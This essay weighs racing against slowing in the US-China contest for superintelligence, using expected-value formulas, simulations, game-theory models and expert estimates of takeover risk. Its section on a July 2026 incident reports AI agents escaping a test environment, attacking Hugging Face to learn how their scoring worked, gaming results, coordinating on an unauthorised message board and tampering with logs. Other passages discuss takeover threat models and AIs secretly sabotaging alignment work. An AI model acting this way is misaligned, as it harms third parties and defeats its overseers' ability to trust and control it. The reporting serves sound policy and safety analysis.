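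Surveys have the same gap. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts asked for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. On authoritarian control, it asked only how concerned people should be. More than half of the respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, which can't be compared directly with a 5% probability. Some models do put both dangers into a single calculation, such as the one in niplav's *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024).

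### Why takeover gets the numbers

Estimates of doom are easier to find than estimates of capture. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at between 10% and 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. These estimates aren't all comparable, because some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a more specific estimate from September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

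Part of the explanation is that interviewers ask for p(doom) by name, and even Amodei, who hates the term, answered. There is no equivalent term for the probability of capture. If journalists had spent three years asking AI executives how likely a dictatorship was to use a superintelligence to rule the world, there would probably be a list of those answers too.

For capture to happen, somebody has to solve alignment, China has to reach superintelligence first, its lead has to be decisive, and the Party has to use that lead to dominate others. This complexity doesn't rule out an estimate, since Carlsmith estimated the probability of AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of six steps.

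A better explanation is that readers need less convincing about authoritarian capture than about misalignment. They know that dictatorships exist and that some have conquered their neighbours, so a writer who warns about the CCP can expect them to take the danger seriously without a percentage. No AI has ever taken over a country, so people who warn about that have always been asked how likely it is, and many of them come from a community that likes to answer such questions with numbers. This explanation also fits Alexander and Greenblatt, who readily put odds on almost anything but have put none on capture, a concern they are rarely asked to defend.

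The missing estimates could bias the argument in either direction. A reader who sees 20% for takeover and nothing for capture may treat the risk of capture as zero. Another may see capture called a "grave danger", assume a probability of about 50%, and conclude that almost any risk of takeover is worth accepting to avoid it.

### The case for leaving the blanks

Amodei is the strongest opponent of p(doom) in the table. In November he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a good objection to the single figure he gave in 2025, but he could still give two figures, one for a world that races and one for a world that slows down. He would need a rough idea of both to know that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

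Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks any number for the odds of doom would be a wild guess, though Axios also quotes him calling doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. He is right that nobody can check these estimates against a track record. But he needs some idea of the odds to make that comparison, and so does anyone who advises a government to race or to stop.

People can also misread the numbers. Axios explains that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Some people took Hubinger's estimate for a communications blunder and others for marketing. Such reactions give insiders a reason to say less than they believe. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation Hubinger was defending, wrote that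 many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private (post reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). If that is true, published estimates of takeover may be too low, and readers should hesitate to compare them with estimates of capture, even where both exist.

These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 23%, but they don't excuse leaving out how bad capture would be compared with extinction, which is a value judgement and not a forecast. An advocate who dislikes probabilities could say how much extra risk of extinction they would accept to remove a 10% risk of rule by the CCP. Someone who would accept at most five percentage points thinks capture is half as bad as extinction. Aschenbrenner could do this without predicting anything about AI, and readers would learn more about why he wants to race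 than they would from another estimate of China's chances.

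## How the weights turn into a prescription

Five estimates are enough for a rough calculation of whether the United States should race or slow down. Anyone who writes them down can see which policy their views support and how far each estimate would have to move to change the answer.

### The formula

Let *r* be the chance of misaligned takeover if the United States races, and *s* the chance if it slows. Let *a* be the chance of authoritarian capture if the United States races and no takeover happens, and *b* the corresponding chance if it slows. Let *v* be the value of a captured future on the scale where extinction is 0 and a future led by democracies is 1.

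If the United States races, the world avoids a takeover with probability 1 − r. The future is then worth v with probability a, and 1 otherwise, which averages out at 1 − a(1 − v). Takeover counts as 0, so the expected values are

Racing = (1 − r)(1 − a(1 − v))

Slowing = (1 − s)(1 − b(1 − v))

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is 20% and s is 10%, that a is 10% and b is 50%, and that v is 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76, and slowing is worth 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.675. Racing comes out ahead although it doubles the risk of takeover. The table gives the break-even point for each estimate when the other four stay the same:

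| Estimate | Value in the example | Slowing is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| v, relative value of a captured future | 0.5 | above about 0.73 |
| r, takeover if the US races | 20% | above about 29% |
| b, capture if the US slows | 50% | below about 31% |
| a, capture if the US races | 10% | above about 31% |
| s, takeover if the US slows | 10% | no value is low enough |

In the last row, even a slowdown that removed the whole risk of takeover would be worth only 0.75, because it would still end in capture half the time. Someone with these views would have reason to change their mind if they learned that racing is riskier than they thought, or that a slower America would probably stay ahead, but not if they learned only that slowing is safer.

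Small changes to two estimates can also add up. If r is 25% and b is 40%, slowing is worth 0.72 and racing 0.71. Nobody can estimate these chances to within five or ten percentage points, so two people who read the same evidence could differ by only that much and reach opposite conclusions.

The formula counts every takeover as extinction, though humans might survive some. It also assigns a value of 1 to every future without takeover or capture, though Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. If that danger lowered the average value of an American-led future to 0.9, a captured future valued at 0.5 would be worth 56% as much instead of 50%, and the case for racing would be slightly weaker. The formula also omits war, so anyone who expects a race to cause one should value racing less than the formula implies.

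### Why the changes matter more than the totals

Setting the two expected values equal and rearranging them gives a simpler test. As long as racing makes capture less likely overall, it is the better policy if

1 − v > (r − s) / [(1 − s)b − (1 − r)a]

The fraction divides the takeover risk that racing adds by the capture risk that it removes, accounting for the chance that a takeover happens first. In the example, racing raises the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points and cuts the overall chance of capture from 45% to 8%, or 37 points. Ten divided by 37 is 0.27, so racing is worth it for anyone who thinks capture would destroy more than 27% of the future's value.

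The test depends on differences between the policies, so it can give the opposite answer to the one a person's fears suggest. Carla and David both think a captured future would be worth 0.5:

| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover if the US races | 60% | 15% |
| Takeover if the US slows | 58% | 5% |
| Capture if the US races and there is no takeover | 5% | 60% |
| Capture if the US slows and there is no takeover | 30% | 65% |
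| Expected value of racing | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Expected value of slowing | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Carla thinks takeover is more likely than not, and she puts the overall chance of capture at only 2% if America races, but she should still want America to race. David thinks capture is more than three times as likely as takeover if America races, but he should want it to slow down. Both expect racing to cut the overall chance of capture by about 11 percentage points, but Carla thinks it would add only two points of takeover risk, while David thinks it would add ten. If a survey asked them only which danger they feared more, their answers would wrongly suggest that Carla should favor slowing down and David should favor racing.

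The severity of capture still matters because it determines how much extra takeover risk is worth accepting to avoid capture. David would switch to racing if he came to think that a captured future was worth almost nothing.

If r and s are equal, the risk of takeover doesn't affect which policy is better, and racing wins whenever it makes capture less likely. With both at 20% in the first example, racing is worth 0.76 and slowing 0.60. With both at 95%, racing still wins, but only by 0.048 to 0.038. For Marc Andreessen, r and s are roughly equal because he thinks both are close to zero. They are also equal for a fatalist who expects AI to escape at the same rate whatever anyone does. They aren't for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a long global ban and expect it to cut the risk a great deal.

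If a and b are equal, racing to beat China to superintelligence does nothing to prevent capture. Slowing down is then better if it lowers the risk of takeover and leads to a future better than extinction. Harjas's argument about stolen models works this way.

A value of v below zero means that capture is worse than extinction, as the slogan "Better dead than Red" implies if taken literally. At v = −1, racing in the first example is worth 0.64 and slowing is worth 0, the same as certain extinction. Someone who puts v at zero or higher should race only if racing reduces capture risk by more than it raises takeover risk, but at v = −1 it makes sense to accept up to two points of extinction risk to remove one point of capture risk.

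### niplav's simulation

The forum writer niplav put a number on every one of these estimates in 2024, out of frustration with debates in which nobody did. The model concerns "transformative AI", a looser term than superintelligence, and counts extinction as 0. It gives a value of 1 to a future in which a multinational project builds the AI first, without time pressure. These are the average inputs:

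| Who builds it | Risk of extinction | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China builds it while the US isn't racing | 15% | 0.85 |
| A multinational project | 2% | 1 |

Each input is a range centred on one of these averages. A Monte Carlo simulation drew values from the ranges many thousands of times and averaged the results. Some ranges are wide. For example, the value of a future in which China wins a race follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that future is worse than extinction in about one in 20 draws.

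The winner is whichever side has the earlier arrival date for its AI. For the American system, niplav gives a 70% chance to a distribution centred on 2035 and a 30% chance to a much wider one centred on 2060, which puts the median around 2037. The Chinese dates follow the same pattern a year later. If the United States doesn't race, China always builds the AI first and takes about four years longer. A multinational project would take about 20 years longer than America would in a race. The totals don't include any value for the extra years of ordinary life before the AI arrives.

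Racing had a higher average value than not racing, at 0.754 against 0.722, which surprised niplav. The medians were further apart, at 0.777 for racing and 0.708 for not racing, and the results for not racing were more spread out.

niplav then tested a third policy, in which America gives up racing and tries to persuade China to join the multinational project. With a 10% chance of success, this policy was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing. With a 20% chance it was worth 0.774, slightly more. niplav's summary says that the campaign is worthwhile at 20% or above, but that is only the next figure tested. By the average values, the break-even point is near 13%. niplav presents the model as a dialogue, and the character who favours racing finds a 10% chance of success reasonable and 20% too high to believe. The answer changes between the two.

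The averages also explain why racing won. For these inputs to give 0.754, the United States must win only about 53% of the races. The average risk of extinction in a race is then just under 15%, almost the same as the risk without one, which is close to the case where r equals s. Racing wins because a future led by America is worth a little more than one led by China.

### Changing the inputs

Only the first row of the next table comes from niplav. The other rows are simple sums with the average inputs, and nobody has run the full simulation again to check them:

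| Change | Racing | Not racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The US wins 90% of races | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| China has only a 50% chance of being first if the US slows | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Both of those changes | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Extinction risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| A future led by China is worth 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.30 | 0.28 |

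The United States wins so few of niplav's races because the simulation draws each country's date separately, so uncertainty about whether the AI arrives in the 2030s or the 2060s outweighs a one-year lead. In reality, if the technology turns out to be hard, it will be hard for both countries. A reader suggested tying the Chinese date to the American one, with a gap of about a year, give or take another year. America would then win about 84% of the time. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America's advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years, which could justify the 90% in the table. niplav did tie the dates together and reported no perceptible change, which is hard to explain unless the new version left the size of the lead very uncertain.

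The third row drops the assumption that China is certain to be first if America slows. It uses the same risk for an American project that gets there first anyway as for one in a race. A project under less pressure would presumably be safer, so 0.79 is probably too low.

The 60% and 45% are niplav's own estimates, but niplav used lower risks in the model to take the perspective of a median reader. With the higher risks, slowing is clearly better than racing. Racing would be worse even if America were certain to win, since its value would then be only 0.38. So the model's headline conclusion, that racing can be better, doesn't follow from niplav's own risk estimates.

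But even with those estimates, racing moves narrowly ahead again in the last row, where a future led by China is worth 0.5. The break-even point is about 0.56. Two people who share niplav's high estimates of extinction could therefore disagree about racing solely because one of them places a lower value on life under the CCP. This could not happen in the same way at niplav's original risk estimates, because there racing beats not racing even when a future led by China is worth 0.85.

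### What readers objected to

niplav kept the estimated risk from a Chinese project fairly low, partly because success at alignment may depend more on how hard the problem is than on how hard people try. One reader objected, "You assume the conclusion," and argued that races are bad precisely because they favour whoever tries least. niplav answered that effort does matter in the model, since a Chinese project becomes five percentage points safer without a race and a multinational project is much safer still. That is true, but the model also replaces a possible American winner with a certain Chinese one, which cancels the gain. Another reader thought that an unhurried Chinese project would be safer than an American one in a race. The result does depend on this estimate, because not racing would come out ahead if the risk from an unhurried Chinese project were below about 11%, instead of 15%.

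Another complaint was that so many guesses produce only false precision, so people might as well rank the outcomes from best to worst. niplav replied that a ranking leaves out how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. Those likelihoods matter, since Carla and David agree about how good every outcome is but still need different policies. The complaint is partly fair, though, because a gap of 0.03 between two sums of guesses is no reason to prefer either policy.

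The most serious objection is that the model treats China's behaviour as fixed. China may speed up if America does, and there is a good chance it will slow down if America does. niplav accepted this and regretted not knowing how to include it in the model. Several readers added that few people want America to stop regardless of what China does. Some would have America pause, see whether China follows, and start again if it doesn't. An advocate of an international project said that America should keep racing until China signs an agreement, because a rival that knows America will never compete has no reason to negotiate. Both strategies make America's speed depend on what China does, so comparing "race" with "don't race" can't evaluate either.

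### When the rival responds

A high value of b gives America a reason to race only if racing doesn't add too much risk. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and no city can learn which by watching the others hurry. Other people's racing is evidence about a and b, but arguing for joining them also requires estimates of r and s.

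Whether two rivals could both hold back depends on what each would gain by breaking an agreement. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each of two countries either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, nothing changes and both score 0. If one builds alone, it gains W with probability 1 − q and suffers a disaster that costs D with probability q. Breaking the pause is therefore a bad bet if

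q > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a "stag hunt", another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country can't lose if its rival really has paused. Fear of the CCP is therefore no reason to break a pause that China is keeping, but it does affect how sure America needs to be that China is keeping it. Suppose that q is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, America should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that China will too. If losing is three times as bad as that, America needs to be at least 62% confident. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, how bad losing would be matters even in a joint pause, because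 a country that has paused can still win or lose the race.

How quickly each side would discover cheating also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a working agreement a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, and suggests that a cheater's chance of winning might be close to 50% if the other side notices quickly, or much higher if it doesn't. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. With a 50% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.8, which is less than keeping the agreement. With an 80% chance, it is worth 1.28, which gives each side a reason to cheat.

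In these models, a greater danger makes restraint easier. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, although two countries may still race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies instead of countries and finds that a higher risk of disaster and faster progress in safety both favour a slower pace.

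Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe would hit both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm appears in both sides' payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to deploy its system first. A larger catastrophe then deters neither side and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where rational competitors deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if neither had.

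The results differ because the models start at different moments. Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries would start a race, and Tan asks what they would do in the middle of one, when a rival is about to deploy. At that point holding back no longer prevents the catastrophe, which is the case where r equals s. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. Both assumptions are plausible for the last weeks of a close race. Years earlier, slowing down can still give both sides time to make their systems safer, so the risk doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes making reckless developers liable for the damage and sharing the winner's prize. Sharing the prize raises v because it makes defeat less terrible.

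### Enmity

The formula treats v and r as separate estimates, but fear of losing can itself make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a simple model. Each team has a level of skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

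A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity", e, measures how bad the team thinks a rival's success is compared with disaster. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. On the scale used here, e is 1 − v. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, so they don't cover negative values of v.

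Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth the safety level times e, since that is the difference between its own AI working and a rival's. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

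safety = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable and leaves the cost of cutting corners unchanged, so every team cuts more of them. If there are two teams and μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Relative value of a rival's win (v) | Enmity (e) | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
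|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The exact percentages mean little because they depend on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A higher μ lowers all the risks. Extra competitors usually raise them. With five teams at an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster in the third column rises from zero to 60%. But Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the risk.

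Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing can't react to a narrow gap. Their model assumes that everyone is racing, whereas countries that have agreed to slow down need to see whether the other side is keeping its word. This difference explains the apparent conflict with later work on agreements, including a model cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) in which hidden capabilities make slowing harder to sustain.

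Abraham and colleagues object that the 2013 model ignores why anyone invests in the race. Its teams choose how careful to be but cannot drop out. Roussel and colleagues add the option of a pause and let a catastrophe be worse than losing. Making a catastrophe worse has the same effect as reducing enmity in the 2013 model, because in their terms enmity equals W / (1 + C), where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from a catastrophe. Adding the pause changes the model more, because it allows a situation they call "subversion", in which a cautious leader pauses and a rival that is behind uses the chance to race.

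*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis by Currie (2026), reuses the enmity parameter and puts it at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, based on how the winners of the Second World War treated the losers. The Allies' treatment of Japan is weak evidence of how the CCP would treat a defeated America, but the model gives a sense of the stakes. At an enmity of 0.3, a large enough lead allows the leader to be as careful as it would be without a rival, and the chance of survival is about 67%. With half that lead, the chance falls to about 25%. Currie also finds that a leader can discourage its rival by moving further ahead, or by spending more on safety, which makes losing to it more acceptable.

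Hostility between the two countries complicates the case for racing to prevent capture. In the worked example, lowering v from 0.5 to 0.2 increases racing's advantage over slowing from about 0.09 to 0.20, if nothing else changes. But if leaders in both countries come to fear defeat that much, they will also take more risks. If that raised r from 20% to above about 41%, it would cancel the case for racing.

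The leaders' fears can also differ from those of the person doing the calculation. An observer might value life under the CCP at 0.8, while officials in Washington and Beijing think losing would be as bad as extinction. The officials' enmity then raises r, while the observer's v stays high. Both are reasons to slow down, and someone who assumed that everyone dreads defeat equally would miss them.

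## How much slowing reduces the risk of misalignment

The main benefit that could outweigh the downsides of slowing down is a lower chance of misaligned takeover. Estimates of the reduction range from a few percentage points to more than 40, partly because people disagree about how hard alignment is. Extra time matters most if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, a race leaves enough time to solve it, and if it is so hard that no delay governments could arrange would be enough, slowing only postpones the takeover.

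### When extra time helps

Suppose that a superintelligence is safe if researchers have had long enough to learn how to align it, and takes over if they haven't. A delay then prevents takeover only if they need more time than a race allows, but no more than the delay adds. The table gives the invented views of three people:

| Extra time alignment needs, beyond what a race allows | Elena | Farid | Gita |
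|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Up to one year | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| One to ten years | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| More than ten years, or no amount is enough | 2% | 15% | 85% |
| Takeover risk in a race | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Reduction from a one-year delay | 3 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Reduction from a ten-year delay | 8 points | 35 points | 10 points |

Gita expects a race to end in disaster and Elena doesn't, but on both their views a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of misalignment by about the same amount. The reduction would be far larger on Farid's view, because he thinks alignment may well be hard but solvable. Even on his view, a one-year delay would reduce the risk by only 10 points, so anyone who argues for slowing needs to say for how long.

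The model treats every year as equally useful, which is unrealistic. Researchers may learn more from a year with highly capable models than from a year with weak ones, and they learn nothing from a delay if their employers use the time for something else.

### Matching the strategy to the difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as examining a model's internal activity or using AI to help people supervise stronger AI. At levels 8 to 10, alignment either requires a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

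They compare three strategies. Under "cooperative development", several developers work under national and international rules and build defensive technologies first. Under "strategic advantage", the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, at least in effect, and races. A "global moratorium" slows or halts frontier development everywhere. The best choice also depends on how soon AI can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, a lower bar than superintelligence:

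| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years away | 5 to 20 years away | Over 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Levels 4–7 | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development, or strategic advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
| Levels 8–10 | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least up to about ten years | Cooperative development |

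Racing does best here when AI is close and alignment is easy or moderately hard. Martin and colleagues call racing a "suicide race" when alignment is hardest, because any system would turn on its makers, whoever they were.

They recommend a moratorium at the levels where Gita benefits least from a delay. The two results are compatible because her delays end after one or ten years, and somebody then builds the system. A moratorium that lasts until researchers find a solution keeps the risk low for as long as it holds, even if they never find one. Yudkowsky and Soares want a long ban for this reason.

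Martin and colleagues also favour a moratorium when AI is extremely close, even if alignment is fairly easy, partly because societies would have no time to prepare for misuse. Their 2024 example of an "extremely short" timeline was 2027, which is now next year. But they assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. They consider a moratorium the least likely of the three to be adopted, and warn that one that failed, slowing only the most careful developers, could be much worse than none.

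Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can't rely on the top row alone, because a 10% chance of being in the bottom row may be the largest danger they face. But a needless moratorium would mean losing years of benefits and possibly the lead over China.

### Estimates of the gap

Ryan Greenblatt has set out plans A to D, each assuming less political will and less time than the one before. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He puts the risk of takeover at about 50% if developers make only a small extra effort.

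He thinks the gap is this large because risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Basic methods for supervising systems smarter than their overseers have worked better than he expected, although researchers have put less effort into them than he hoped. He also expects many current methods to stop working once models far exceed human ability. On this view, alignment is hard but solvable, and extra time and effort achieve the most on problems of that kind.

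Greenblatt's two cases differ in more than time. So do the careful and rushed alignment teams in Scott Alexander's 20-point estimate, because the careful team also has plenty of computing power. By Alexander's other estimates, companies have already removed 30 points of risk without any slowdown, by doing more safety work than commercial incentives encourage.

A close race puts pressure on the safety budget as well as the schedule, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn. That makes it harder for America to spend more on safety while continuing at full speed, which a supporter of racing could reasonably favor. Neither Greenblatt nor Alexander says how much of the gap would remain if a racing country managed to protect its safety work from that pressure.

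Amodei claims that an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, but he gives no figure. In November he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) agrees that slowing would help but thinks it would take many years of slowing to make the risks very small. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

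Whether a delay would need to last one year or many depends largely on whether AI can do alignment research. Alexander thinks that an AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to solve alignment, because a company could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work. The danger is that an AI nobody can stop might arrive first. A delay is most valuable after the automated researchers exist but before the unstoppable AI does.

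Automating alignment research only works if people can trust the automated researchers. Alexander worries that alignment is partly philosophical, so there are fewer clear right answers to train on, and that a misaligned AI might do the work badly on purpose. But he thinks good oversight could plausibly catch such an AI, because it would want its successor to share its own goals and so would need to solve alignment in secret while showing people something else. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating this research "nebulous". If he is right, a year of delay adds roughly a year of human research, and one or two years may not be nearly enough.

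Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the risk of AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the risk of going as fast as possible as a 50% chance of disaster. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

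The size of the gap can change the recommendation. The next table keeps the chances of capture from the earlier worked example, 10% if America races and 50% if it slows, and changes only the risks of takeover. Alexander's row assumes levels of 30% and 10%, since his 20 points are only a difference:

| Estimate | Takeover if the US races | Takeover if the US slows | Racing is better only if capture destroys |
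|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 10% | more than 27% of the future's value |
| Alexander's two teams | 30% | 10% | more than 53% |
| Greenblatt's best case against a small extra effort | 50% | 7% | more than 104%, so it must be worse than extinction |

The last row understates the case for slowing, because Greenblatt's 7% assumes international coordination, under which China would presumably be much less likely to win than in the example. The first two rows may overstate the case, since a slowdown of a few months wouldn't turn a rushed team into one that has had years.

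### Signs that alignment is easier than expected

Some researchers have become much more optimistic about alignment. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. If he is right, no slowdown could reduce that chance by more than 8 percentage points. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety a month earlier because he thought current strategies would be enough.

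There are some good reasons for optimism about alignment. Training on huge amounts of human writing gives language models a working knowledge of human values, which researchers in 2019 weren't sure any AI could learn. Companies have also improved their models in small steps, so researchers can correct mistakes along the way. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models on a small scale to test which remedies work.

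Garriga-Alonso is optimistic partly because he believes that no new model will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner assumes that one will when he argues for racing. A supporter of racing who expects such a sudden advantage therefore can't use Garriga-Alonso's argument to dismiss the risk of takeover.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Both therefore think the problem can be solved but will take a lot more work, which again suggests that extra time would be useful.

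### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two investigations found.

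OpenAI's own investigation found that the attack began on 8 July. The company only discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and it admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. The agents behaved worst when they had a nearly impossible task and plenty of time. They used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the hardest 22%. Unintended communication between agents had also risen sharply during training.

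The other investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. They identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. They also tampered with records of their actions.

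Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which asked them to cover only one week of events. The models were also running without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary users will encounter such behaviour, but much better evidence that models that behave well in conversation don't reliably do so on long, difficult tasks they perform on their own.

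The agents were trying to get a good score, and neither investigation found evidence that they were seeking power over people. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that incidents like this are early versions of a takeover, because seizing military power is much harder than hacking a company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a rogue group of agents could instead gain control of an AI company and the systems it builds next. If governments and armies already depended on those systems, taking power would be easier. Steckler and Cotra disagree less about the agents' motives than about how much people will have handed over to AI by the time something goes wrong.

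Better monitoring and stronger isolation would have helped, and OpenAI says it has since improved both. We would expect this if alignment is hard but solvable, although the fixes might stop the visible cheating without removing the tendency that caused it.

Slowing would also give people more time to learn from each incident before models improve further. They need weeks to understand an incident and longer to act on it. The investigators, for example, published their findings on 26 August, seven weeks after the attack began. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

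### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner wants America to gain a lead partly so that it can stop for safety work at the critical moment. This works only if the leader notices the danger and is able and willing to stop. OpenAI took 12 days to identify its own agents as the attackers, and Christiano thinks the companies' methods of assessing risk probably aren't good enough to show when an intelligence explosion is going wrong.

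He also doubts that a leading company could stop without losing its lead. The companies' security is weak enough that if one of them built a very powerful AI and held it back, somebody might well steal it or the methods behind it. That risk would give the company a reason to continue even if it could see its models becoming misaligned. He wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their work. Better security would protect a company's lead and allow it to use that lead to slow down.

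Companies' willingness to slow down is harder to judge, because few have ever been tested. Aschenbrenner saw little sign of it in 2024. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf is sceptical that an industry under this much commercial pressure can police itself, and notes that Anthropic boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion.

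The clearest recent case of slowing is Anthropic's six-week training delay. Amodei said the time would go mainly to protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress by January isn't good enough. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

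The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The project expects more from a waiting period before a company can use each new model to help build the next one:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
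|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the rapid phase of progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
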